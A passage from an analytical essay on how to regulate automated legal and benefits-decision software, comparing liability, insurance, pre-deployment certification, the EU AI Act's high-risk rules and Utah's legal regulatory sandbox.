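The saving in the restaurant example depends on there being many separate premises with separate risks. A program used by thousands of people is more like a single very large restaurant, because a certifier does not have to visit every user. If a review of the benefits system costs £200,000 and the agency decides 400,000 claims, the review costs 50p a claim. The auditor found 700 doubtful refusals in 10,000. If all 700 pensioners appealed and each hearing cost £500, the hearings would cost £350,000, and the data link would still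 need repair. One successful judicial review could cost far less than the hearings, and repeated updates would make certification more expensive, so either approach could turn out cheaper.

Shavell's model assumes that injurers can pay and that harm leads to a suit, and he expects that using both regulation and liability will generally be best. He also argues that compliance with a regulation should not protect a firm from a negligence claim, because regulators cannot economically examine everything a court can.

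The theory needs a further qualification for public agencies, because an agency that loses an appeal normally pays only the benefit it already owed. If most people who are wrongly refused never appeal, the agency may spend less by leaving the fault uncorrected. Its officials may care about the law or bad publicity, but the payment gives them little financial reason to look for other errors.

### The comparison with prior restraint

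Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, objects to advance control on grounds closer to principle. She describes regulating AI legal services now as "akin to prior restraint", meaning the suppression of a publication before release because of the harm it might do. Maya Markovich heads the Justice Technology Association, which represents companies that sell such services, so her members would be the ones needing permission. (She is not the Markovic who studied Wisconsin's lawyers.)

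Her main demand is that regulators should have to show with data that tools cause harm, rather than companies having to show that they are harmless. Regulators should also have to consider whether a restriction would reduce the supply of help. She says 92% of low-income people get no legal help or not enough. She also argues that technology moves too fast for advance rules, because regulators would always be evaluating last year's products, and that product liability and consumer protection law already give customers recourse.

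The analogy is partly right, because wrongful refusals are hard to detect in both cases. Nobody can read a banned book and find that it was harmless. If a regulator refuses to license a good program, nobody can use it and learn that it was good, whereas a bad program on the market at least produces complaints.

The comparison between certification and censorship is weaker on harm. A reader can disagree with a book, but clients usually use a legal program because they cannot judge the answer themselves, and by the time they learn that a deadline was wrong, they may have lost the claim. Human lawyers also need permission to practise, and few people call that censorship. If regulators must wait for data on harm, those data will have to come from harm to the first customers. Markovich accepts that certification for privacy or security might be justified once such data exist, so her disagreement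 with supporters of certification is partly about timing. Her position depends heavily on the recourse she says customers already have.

### Decisions that leave no usable record

A court can review an automated decision only if it can reconstruct how the decision was made. Sales lists a good audit trail as a possible benefit of automation, but warns that it helps only if officials can understand it and the public can see it. A public body facing judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to give the court all the relevant material on how it made the decision. It may be unable to comply if its own staff cannot explain the system.

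*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, distinguishes several causes of opacity in automated decisions. A supplier may keep the system's workings secret. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy because the system was a third party's intellectual property. People without technical training may not understand the information they receive, and a machine-learning model may work in a way that does not correspond to human reasoning. The paper also describes "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build and run a system do not think to record what they did.

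Much research tries to make models explainable. Cobbe, Lee and Singh think this is often the wrong focus, because many faults begin outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or an assumption about the data. Explanations also leave the affected person to make sense of the technology. Their record-keeping framework starts instead from who might need to review the process and what that reviewer would have to know. Disclosing more records does not always help, because an agency that releases 40,000 pages of logs can hide the relevant entry as effectively as one that discloses nothing, even if it doesn't mean to.

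This answer works well for many disputes. The widow's tribunal needs only to compare her letter with the summary, and can do so without knowing why the language model dropped the last paragraph. In *Bridges*, too, the question about bias was what the police had done to check the software, and a court could answer that from ordinary records without examining the model's inner workings.

But the agency has little reason to preserve evidence against itself. Someone must therefore require record-keeping at the design stage, which is a form of control before deployment, though much lighter than certification. Private companies pose a harder problem. According to a contribution to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, litigation can force disclosure, but companies do not generally owe the transparency expected of public authorities, and courts mostly deal with the effects on particular individuals.

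### Suppliers that escape liability or cannot pay

When a lawyer uses the software, it is fairly clear that the lawyer is responsible for its mistakes. In the American case *Symbionics v. Ortlieb*, a lawyer missed a filing deadline because his computer's calendar had slipped back from January 2010 to January 2009. The court blamed the lawyer for failing to notice. In *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent "Robot Lawyers"*, a law student's article, Loy (2022) reasons that a lawyer who relies on AI will likewise be held responsible for its mistakes.

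When no lawyer is involved, each of the usual claims faces obstacles. Malpractice generally requires a lawyer-client relationship, and courts in some states have held that someone who is not a lawyer cannot form one. Nevada's supreme court disagreed and allowed a malpractice claim against a law clerk who had tried to provide legal services. Product liability may not apply, because software and advice are intangible. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers physical danger, which a bad legal document does not pose. A negligence claim is still possible, but a company might argue that relying on the software was reasonable. The contract may also weaken the user's position. DoNotPay, which sold automated help with parking tickets and small claims, had terms requiring users to cover the company's losses.

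Loy also suggests that a company might escape liability because nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous program would do. This argument is less convincing for ordinary errors, since a faulty legal program can be expected to give wrong legal advice, as Loy concedes for the software of the time. The more troubling examples involve a program doing something unrelated to its job, such as hacking into a user's computer. Even without the foreseeability argument, there is enough doubt to weaken Markovich's assurance that product liability already protects customers.

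Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, accept most of this criticism and propose insurance in place of lawsuits. They add that people turn to legal AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, but would need one to sue its supplier. A company would buy liability cover before offering its service, and a user who lost out through an error would claim directly from the insurer, which would pay if the error fell into an agreed category. If a mistake led a court to dismiss a $5,000 small claim, for example, the insurer might pay the user $5,000 and recover a $1,000 deductible from the company.

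The insurer would also monitor the software through automated audits, random samples and complaints, and raise the premium of a company whose product performed badly. Because nobody yet has good data on such errors, Amir and colleagues would first cover simple ones, such as missed filing deadlines, and later add mistakes of legal strategy.

Direct payment would help people who rarely receive damages. The $5,000 example is generous, since the user might have lost the case anyway, and a malpractice court would consider the odds. Some overpayment may be worth accepting to keep payouts simple. An insured company may also take less care. Shavell shows that this problem disappears if the insurer can observe the level of care and set premiums to match, and an insurer can probably test a program more easily than it can watch a solicitor at work.

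*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on advanced AI, identifies a more basic limit on liability insurance, which can regulate only conduct that exposes a company to liability. A company that expects to escape malpractice and product claims has little reason to buy a policy. Amir and colleagues leave open whether the law should require insurance, but if it doesn't, the companies with the weakest products and the fewest assets seem the least likely to buy it.

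Insurance works best when losses are independent, because many premiums then pay for a few claims. A wrong time limit in a program with 10,000 users could produce thousands of claims in the same month. Capping cover would protect the insurer but leave some users without full compensation. A prudent insurer would want to test the program before covering it. If cover were compulsory, a program that no insurer would accept could not lawfully be sold.

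## The case for certification before deployment

Certification lets a public authority, or a body it appoints, keep a weak program off the market, a power that compulsory insurance would give to private insurers. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue that using a high-risk AI system should be unlawful until its provider proves that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

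At the imaginary agency that pays the winter heating supplement, security would mean that outsiders cannot alter a claim. Non-discrimination would mean that the software does not wrongly refuse widowed claimants more often than divorced ones. Accuracy would apply to the register entries as well as to the decisions based on them. To show appropriateness, the agency would have to justify using a population register, which exists for other purposes, to find out who lives alone. Correctability would require that the widow have a workable way to correct a wrong entry.

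Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) is a well-known forerunner of the proposal. The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may go on sale. Tutt wanted a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective.

### Putting the burden of proof on the provider

Someone who challenges a decision in court usually has to show what was wrong with it. Under a licensing system, the provider has to show that its software is sound, and nobody may use the software if the evidence is inconclusive. Malgieri and Pasquale derive this burden of proof from the GDPR, which makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they handle personal data lawfully. They interpret that duty to mean that an automated decision is presumed illegal until the organisation justifies it.

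In this argument, justifying a decision means comparing it with an outside standard, here the statute, and proving that the two agree. The agency can easily explain that the software refused the widow because the register listed another adult at her address. But it could not justify the refusal, because she does live alone.

The provider can usually produce the evidence more easily than the person appealing. Before refusing anybody, the agency could visit 500 households and compare its findings with the register. The widow could not do this for her appeal, and would have no reason to. Malgieri and Pasquale add that regulators are short of money and staff, that litigation takes years, and that large companies can treat a small fine as a business expense. Suppose a program gives 200 people a week the wrong deadline for suing, and the first of them to go to court wins after 18 months. By then,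 about 15,600 people will have received the wrong date.

Maya Markovich takes almost the opposite position. She wants regulators to produce data on harm before they restrict a legal tool. The choice between the two positions matters most when nobody yet knows whether a tool works, because whoever bears the burden of proof will then lose.

Malgieri and Pasquale also expect companies to object on free speech grounds, at least in the United States. They compare a licence to a city's parade permit and point to a 2021 case about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The court held that an Illinois privacy law did not target the content of speech, and so applied a less demanding constitutional test. That precedent may not help much with legal software. Clearview collected images of faces, whereas legal software provides advice, and a regulator who tests whether the advice is correct is judging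 its content.

One argument for certifying AI before deployment is that some harms are too serious for compensation to repair. This applies readily to law. A family that wins its appeal after an eviction may find someone else living in the flat, and a person wrongly deported may have to argue the case from abroad. The argument is weaker when only money is at stake and the other side can pay it back, as with a miscalculated parking fine. It therefore supports certification much more strongly for some legal software than for the rest.

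Malgieri and Pasquale's other argument about harm is that once people rely on a harmful system, a regulator does harm whether it stops the system or leaves it running. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the authority was right to act, but report that many users suffered distress. Their evidence is thin, since one of the press reports they cite about Replika is about users upset by a change in the chatbot's behaviour, but the problem is real. If a court ordered the benefits agency to switch off its software in January, officers would have to take over the claims, and pensioners might again wait ten weeks for heating money. A judge who foresees this may hesitate to make the order.

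Certification avoids that dilemma only for faults that someone can find before launch. The agency changed its data link six months after launch, so a licensing authority that discovered the fault would have faced the same choice as the court.

Malgieri and Pasquale do not expect a licence to be enough by itself, because a company might promise to meet the standards and later abandon them. They want regulators and courts to keep their existing powers, and suggest regular audits and licences that expire unless renewed, as driving licences do. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices and extend the licensing duty gradually. The duty could apply to systems that affect more than a million people, although they recognise that a small company can also build a dangerous product. They leave the question of when an authority should refuse a licence to later work. This is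 a large gap for legal software, because a provider cannot prove that its program is accurate enough until someone decides how accurate it has to be.

### The EU's rules for courts and arbitration

The law closest to this model is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft's approach "timid". The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and it lists the uses that count as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with the latest changes marked.

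One entry on the list covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A service like the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would almost certainly count if it handled cases in the EU, because it analyses the issues and drafts an award. An assistant like Garfield.Law's would not, because it helps a creditor rather than the court. Most legal help that companies sell to the public is outside the entry for the same reason.

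A separate entry covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, which appears to include the imaginary agency's language model. But the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. An agency that dropped the language model and kept the register test would probably have no duties under the Act, even though the register test caused the systemic error.

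A system on the list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished draft
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
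- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents

A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments before publication, are not high-risk in the first place.

The exemption for preparation seems the hardest to apply. An officer refused the widow after reading a summary that left out her son's move, yet summarising a claimant's letter looks like preparation. Canada's rules cover such software, but an EU provider could argue that its tool was only preparatory. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. National authorities may ask to see the reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified this registration but kept it.

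If no exemption applies, the provider has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then shows that it has met them through a conformity assessment. For AI used in courts and arbitration, this has three steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, complies with the Act.
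2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after launch, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. If it later substantially changes the system, it must repeat the assessment. A court that adopts the system must also assess how using it could affect people's fundamental rights.

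No outsider takes part in the three steps. The European Union notes in the preamble to the 2026 changes that, among the uses on this list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors. A public authority can fine the provider of a system that does not comply and order the provider to withdraw it, but the authority will normally first examine a system for judicial use when it is already on the market. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would require the authority's permission before deployment. The EU in effect requires providers to prepare before deployment and enforces the rules afterwards.

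None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2024 Act, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) began the process of amending the Act, and the final changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers of AI for courts, arbitration and benefits decisions now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

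The delay occurred mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Without the remaining standards, a provider must work out for itself what "accurate" requires of a system that drafts awards.

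The postponement also allows some systems to remain uncertified long after the new date. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before then, it may keep selling the same model without an assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The 2024 Act required systems meant for public authorities, which would include courts, to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. A private arbitration service has no such deadline, and it might put off a worthwhile improvement because the change would trigger an assessment.

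Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the requirements for high-risk systems, excessive from the start, were delayed but not relaxed. Raposo objects to the length and difficulty of the requirements, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale worried that the draft covered too few systems and that the public would see too little of the paperwork. Both criticisms could be right, because a company can spend a great deal on documentation that no outsider reads before launch.

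### Certifying legal assistants task by task

In the United States, certification could allow more software to give legal guidance lawfully. Bonardi and Branting (2024), in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, propose that regulators lift the ban on unauthorised practice for programs that pass a test. They reason that the ban exists to protect people from incorrect guidance, so it serves no purpose against a source that has proved accurate. Their scheme is for people who go to court without a lawyer, many of whom already ask chatbots for help.

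The scheme divides legal help into tasks, such as giving general legal information, finding out the user's aims and the facts, identifying a legal remedy, assessing whether the facts support a claim to it, predicting the outcome, and drafting a document for the court. A "capability" is a piece of software that performs one such task in a particular area of law, for example by drafting a tenant's answer to an eviction claim. The certifier examines each capability separately, because software that drafts well may predict badly.

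Each test needs a scoring method and a pass mark. In one of Bonardi and Branting's examples, a program predicts whether a court will grant an injunction to a tenant whose home is unfit to live in. The score gives equal weight to the share of predicted wins that were real and the share of real wins that the program predicted. The example pass mark is 0.95 out of 1. For a program that interviews users, the example pass mark is 90% of interviews successfully completed.

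Under one proposal, a system would pass the drafting test if it scored at least 85 on Bleu, which measures how closely a text resembles a model answer. This is a poor measure of legal quality. A tenant's defence that stated the landlord gave notice, when it should have stated that he gave no notice, would match the model answer almost word for word but could lose the tenant her home.

The test questions would come from public benchmarks, which are shared collections of problems with known answers. Bonardi and Branting find at least one existing collection for each of the six tasks. However, the match is often loose. *LawBench*, their example for drawing out a user's aims and facts, deals mainly with Chinese law, and the collection for assessing a claim is about tax statutes. *LegalBench* covers 162 tasks in English, but most of them are useful to lawyers and not to people without one. Bonardi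 and Branting acknowledge that many collections are specific to one place or area of law, and offer them as evidence that researchers could build the rest. A state that wanted to certify eviction advice would have to commission its own questions first. (Whether good results on such questions carry over to real clients is a separate problem.)

To set the pass mark, the regulator compares the value of correct advice with the cost of wrong advice. Let *A* be the average value of correct advice, *B* the average cost of wrong advice, and α the share of users who get correct advice. With *U* users, the total benefit is *U* × *A* × α and the total cost is *U* × *B* × (1 − α). The number of users cancels out, and the benefit is larger when

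α > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If wrong advice does as much harm as correct advice does good, the program does more good than harm when it is right more than half the time. If wrong advice does twice as much harm, the program has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. A pass mark of 95% would suit advice that does 19 times as much harm when wrong as it does good when right.

The result depends heavily on how the regulator estimates *B*. Bonardi and Branting suggest valuing correct advice at what a lawyer would charge for it. Suppose that is $300, and wrong advice causes the user to lose a $5,000 claim. The program then needs to be right 94% of the time. But if half of the users who lose after wrong advice would have lost without any advice, the average cost of wrong advice falls to $2,500 and the required accuracy to 89%. The formula also uses averages, so a program can pass if it is excellent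 on routine cases but bad on the few in which someone could lose custody of a child. A regulator could deal with that by certifying the two kinds of case separately, though this would require more tests.

Testing each task separately creates another difficulty, because a tenant who uses the assistant for all six needs every result to be right. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all six will be right in about 74% of cases. Errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would raise that figure, but the whole assistant could still be much less reliable than any one of its certified parts.

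Bonardi and Branting offer regulators three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, the regulator measures *A* and *B* from real data. At the middle level, it estimates them using best and worst cases. At the loosest level, the provider only discloses how accurate its software is, and nobody has to weigh costs against benefits. The scheme tests only accuracy, which is one of Malgieri and Pasquale's five requirements, so a program could pass even if it stored its users' confessions insecurely.

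California has considered official approval for this kind of software. In November 2023 a State Bar committee on professional conduct advised the Bar to work with the legislature on whether legal generative AI products "should be licensed or regulated and, if so, how", as Bonardi and Branting report. It also suggested that the Bar work with the legislature and the state's supreme court on whether California needed a clearer definition of unauthorised practice of law. Any clarification should come before a scheme of exemptions, because a company can't tell whether an exemption is worth having until it knows what the ban on unauthorised practice covers.

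### Self-assessment, capture and false assurance

An obvious objection to the EU's procedure is that providers assess their own products, even though they have a financial interest in the result. They also decide whether their products need an assessment at all. Self-assessment still has some value, since providers know their systems better than anyone and do find faults in them, as the American Arbitration Association did, though only after release. An outside assessor would help, but less so if the provider chooses and pays the assessor.

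Even a lenient self-assessment leaves a dated file that a court can use to see how the system was meant to work. The file is less useful to the person affected, because the draft Act that Malgieri and Pasquale examined kept it confidential. They want providers to publish the justification, or a summary, so that people can use it to challenge decisions. If the heating agency had to publish its reasons for trusting the population register, the widow's adviser would know which reasons to challenge.

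Another objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies or profession it is supposed to control. This is an obvious concern in legal services, where lawyers often have a strong influence on the bodies that regulate them and would lose work to a good program. Bonardi and Branting would let those bodies set the pass mark. A pass mark of 99% can appear to protect the public while keeping every competitor out. Bonardi and Branting leave lawyers' lost fees out of their calculation because clients save the same amount, but a regulator under pressure from its members might count those fees anyway. Bonardi and Branting prefer to delegate the decision to an independent certifier, which should reduce the danger of capture by lawyers.

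Established software companies might capture the certifier instead. They can supply the experts who write the standards, and they can afford the process. The £200,000 review that would cost the benefits agency 50p a claim would cost a newcomer with 1,000 cases £200 each. Malgieri and Pasquale would soften this by putting the heaviest duties on large companies first, but they would also fund the regulator from licence fees, which could make it reluctant to lose its biggest payers. The EU's transitional rule also favours incumbents, since a model on sale before December 2027 can avoid an assessment that a new competitor must carry out. These are reasons to expect capture, but they do not show that it has happened. Published tests and pass marks would make capture easier to notice, because a rejected company could show that it had scored higher than an approved one.

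Finally, people may take approval as a guarantee. An officer who already signs refusals without opening the letters has even less reason to open them once the software is certified. This would add to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A company might also use its certificate as a defence when a client sues. Shavell argues that compliance should not protect a firm from a negligence claim. This is especially relevant here because a program can meet a 95% pass mark and still give wrong advice to 500 of its 10,000 users. If the certificate blocked their claims, those 500 would be worse off than the customers of an uncertified company.

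The wording of the certificate can reduce this danger. Unlike a CE mark, a certificate could tell users that the program answered 95% of test questions on Ohio eviction law correctly in March, that it has not been tested on questions about mobile homes, and that they can still sue if it is wrong.

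## The case for staged permission under supervision

A certificate that leaves users free to sue combines a check before deployment with a remedy afterwards. Several economists and legal reformers argue that combining the two usually works better than either alone. One version is staged permission, in which a regulator gives a supplier limited approval under supervision, then widens, narrows or withdraws it as results come in.

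### Why a modest standard can work alongside liability

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) starts from two weaknesses of liability: some suppliers are never sued, and others could not pay damages. Regulation is also imperfect because the regulator cannot tell which suppliers could do the most harm, so it sets one standard for everyone.

Under liability alone, a supplier plans for a loss equal to the chance that a victim sues multiplied by the harm or the supplier's assets, whichever is smaller. If a faulty program would cost its users £1 million, but its supplier has only £400,000 and the chance of a suit is 50%, the supplier plans for a loss of £200,000 and spends too little on prevention. Under regulation alone, the best uniform standard is the level of care that suits a supplier whose potential harm is average. That standard is probably too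 strict for software that appeals parking fines and too lax for software that advises on child custody.

If both controls apply, each supplier takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that its potential liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Liability pushes the more dangerous suppliers above the standard. The regulator can then lower the standard to suit the less dangerous suppliers, which waste less money on care they do not need.

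The working-paper version, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes a numerical example. Potential harm varies evenly between suppliers, from $10,000 to $100,000 an accident. If regulation is the only control, the best standard makes every supplier spend $86.12 on care. If liability applies as well, the best standard depends on how well liability works:

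| Supplier's assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard | Suppliers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those whose potential harm is below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those whose potential harm is below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

If suppliers have assets of $60,000 and there is a 50% chance of a suit, the threat of damages is too weak to push even the most dangerous supplier's level of care above $86.12, so liability adds nothing. If instead every victim sues and every supplier can pay in full, liability alone produces the right amount of care and the best standard is zero. Between these extremes, combining the two controls works better than using either alone. The standard also matters more if the regulator knows of a danger that suppliers underestimate. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard rises from $70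 to $81 when suppliers underestimate the harm from an accident by $10,000.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, based on a different weakness in liability. Under a negligence rule, a supplier may not know beforehand how much care a court will require. For example, the supplier of a legal program may find no precedent on how many test cases it should run.

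This uncertainty affects the supplier's incentive to take care in two opposite ways. A careless supplier might escape liability, which weakens the incentive, but a little extra care improves the chance of satisfying the court, which strengthens it. Let C(x) be the cost of taking care x, A(x) the expected losses from accidents, and R(x) the probability that a court would find x insufficient. The best level of care for society minimises C(x) + A(x), but the supplier minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x). The supplier therefore takes too little care if courts are very unpredictable and too much if they are only slightly unpredictable.

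A minimum standard increases care in both situations. The supplier now knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so the remaining possibilities are all stricter. The minimum therefore helps if suppliers were taking too little care and makes matters worse if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, it should be lower than the ideal level of care, because suppliers will go beyond it. An earlier version of the article, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. New legal software is presumably closer to genetic engineering. (The published proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed in a comment by adding a mild assumption.)

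Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, criticises both models. The regulator in the 1990 article could require the ideal level of care, making liability unnecessary. In Shavell's model, the benefit of combining the two controls depends on courts failing to correct for victims who do not sue. If, for example, half the victims sue and courts double the damages, one control alone is always enough, provided that all suppliers have the same assets.

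Schmitz then shows that combining a standard with liability helps if suppliers' assets vary and enough suppliers are poor. The standard controls the poor suppliers, whom damages cannot deter, and liability controls the rich ones. This fits legal software, where start-ups compete with large companies. It also counts against Malgieri and Pasquale's suggestion that licensing should begin with the largest companies. On Schmitz's reasoning, start-ups with no assets to lose most need a standard set in advance, unless a large company could do more damage than it could pay for.

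*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports using both controls when victims receive only partial compensation, as with deaths and serious injuries.

In these models, the regulator has a good idea of how much harm suppliers could do on average. With a new kind of legal program, nobody has that information yet, and staged permission is a way to get it. Suppose a program gives wrong advice to 5% of its clients. If it opens to 10,000 people at once, 500 receive wrong advice. If the regulator limits it to 200 clients and has someone check every answer, about ten receive wrong advice and the checker will almost certainly notice. But a rarer fault that affects one client in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among the first 200, so supervision has to continue after the regulator lifts the limit.

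### Mayson's rules before, during and after a service

Stephen Mayson, an honorary professor of law at University College London, proposed a version of this combination for all legal services in England and Wales. His independent review took two years, consulted more than 340 parties and ended in June 2020, according to New Law Journal's *Mayson review calls for single regulator* (2020).

Legal Futures' *Mayson calls for single regulator of all legal services* reports that Mayson would regulate services instead of lawyers, whether or not the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves those services. Regulation would be stricter where the work poses a greater risk to the public interest. Rules could apply at three points. Before a service begins, a provider might need a qualification or a licence. During the service, it might have to meet standards and accept inspections. Afterwards, the client might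 have a right to complain and receive compensation.

The Legal Services Board (2019), which oversees the separate regulators of each legal profession, summarised Mayson's early thinking as a layered approach. Some form of regulation could apply to all legal work, with more layers for riskier work. In his interim findings, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Regulatory structure for legal services "will struggle to meet demands placed on it"*, Mayson kept authorisation in advance as a possibility for high-risk work. He found a stronger case for it in litigation and court advocacy than in probate work or the administration of oaths, although the 2007 Act reserves all four.

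A commentary in Solicitors Journal sets out a similar scheme in which the rules also depend on the consumer's circumstances. Software that drafts a tenant's defence to eviction might then need approval before it is offered to tenants, but could be sold to solicitors without approval because they are more likely to notice a bad draft.

Mayson's final report would require every provider to register, including technology companies that are now unregulated, and would create a single regulator and a single route for complaints and redress. An English company that sells will-writing software would have to register, and its customers could complain through the same route as a solicitor's clients. The regulator's risk rating would determine whether the company also needed approval before trading. A good argument for rating wills as high-risk is that a customer who has died cannot complain. Registration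 alone is a light check, but the regulator would know which companies to contact about a newly discovered fault, and could withdraw registration from any that ignored the warning.

According to a summary by Lipman, an adviser at the Law Society, Mayson considered the 2007 Act outdated and unsustainable in the long term. The Ministry of Justice had recently indicated it did not plan to review the Act, so Mayson also recommended some shorter-term measures.

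### Utah's legal sandbox

The main trial of staged permission in legal services is in Utah, where the state's supreme court opened the first US regulatory sandbox for such services in August 2020. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a service under a regulator's observation, sometimes with rules relaxed. Businesses in Utah's sandbox may have owners who are not lawyers, or may use software or people without a law licence to do legal work, either of which could otherwise break the state's rules.

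The design came largely from IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that has also evaluated the results. It is therefore partly judging its own idea, although its reports include plenty of criticism.

Utah grades applicants by how much a lawyer is involved:

- **Low:** lawyers provide the service, but other people own, finance or manage the business, or share its fees.
- **Moderate:** software or a person without a law licence provides the service, while a Utah lawyer oversees its development and continues to check its quality.
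- **High:** software or a person without a law licence provides the service with little or no involvement from a lawyer.

The office that runs the scheme first used four grades, called risk levels. It later merged two of them and renamed the grades "innovation levels", because "risk" sounded negative. The grades do not depend on what the client could lose. A program that drafts eviction defences and one that drafts simple business letters would get the same grade if a lawyer supervised both equally closely. Mayson would instead start from the risk of the work.

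An applicant describes its service, assesses the risk to consumers itself, and agrees to background and credit checks on the people who control or finance it. A committee of volunteers votes on whether to recommend the applicant, and the court makes the final decision. Low- and moderate-grade businesses normally receive full authorisation immediately. A high-grade business may not serve clients until its service passes an assessment. After 12 months of satisfactory progress, a business can obtain an annual licence with lighter reporting duties, but it still cannot leave the sandbox with a permanent licence.

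Authorised businesses have to report regularly to the office, and how often depends on their grade. The office used these returns to count clients, services, areas of law and types of provider in its monthly activity reports, which also covered the complaints it had received. Some businesses found the reporting requirements unclear, and one called them the hardest part of participating.

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) compiled the figures from those monthly reports. By January 2024 the office had received 105 applications, and 51 businesses held authorisation and had provided 76,216 services. Clients had made 14 complaints, nine of which concerned one of the three harms the office tracks: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary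 or unsuitable service.

That works out at one complaint for every 5,444 services, and one complaint about harm for every 8,468. (The evaluation gives the overall rate as one in 4,011, which would fit 19 complaints instead of 14.)

### What 14 complaints can show

The low number of complaints is good evidence against some kinds of failure. If a business had taken hundreds of clients' money and done nothing, the office would probably have heard about it. The low number is much weaker evidence about the quality of legal advice. If 1% of the services had gone seriously wrong, there would have been about 762 failures, and nine complaints would be roughly one for every 85 failures. A rate that low is quite possible, since clients often cannot recognise a legal mistake.

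Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category of work in 15 of the first 18 months with figures, and mistakes in this work may not appear for decades. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* also warns clients that the office does not help resolve individual complaints, so a client who mainly wants a refund has little reason to fill it in. There are no equivalent figures for Utah's ordinary lawyers, so nobody can say whether the sandbox did better or worse.

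Audits are more informative than complaints, because an auditor can examine work that no client complained about. The office conducted three during the period, all of moderate-grade businesses, and found no material or substantial harm and at least satisfactory service. Three is very few, but auditing enough services to be useful need not be expensive. If auditors checked 300 services chosen at random and found no serious error, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious error was below 1%. That sample would reveal more about quality than the complaints from all 76,216 services.

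The figures show even less about software. The court authorised only one high-grade business, which withdrew without serving a client, so Utah has produced no results for legal software working without a lawyer's supervision. Its reports also grouped form-filling software with lawyers, and other software with people who had no law licence. About four-fifths of the services fell into the group with lawyers, but the totals don't show how many services came from software.

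### How Utah narrowed the scheme

In March 2023 the court told the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' own organisation, to take over running the scheme. It introduced fees, including $2,000 for a quality audit and an annual payment of $250 plus 0.5% of sandbox revenue. The annual payment later became a flat $5,000, which is trivial for a large company but could matter to a small one. The court also accepted criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive, and required businesses to survey their clients.

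New applicants now had to show that they would reach people whom the legal market served badly. In September 2024 the court specified that these people must be in Utah, and told the office to identify existing businesses that did not qualify so that they could leave or change their status. It also excluded for-profit immigration services. The judges explained that low-grade businesses had taken up a disproportionate share of the office's time. The scheme was designed to concentrate on risk, but people who ran it also told the evaluators that it had over-regulated businesses that posed little risk.

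The office also made less information public. Its last monthly activity report covered January 2024, and it removed the whole series from its website in early 2025. It has since resumed posting monthly figures, but fewer of them and without an archive.

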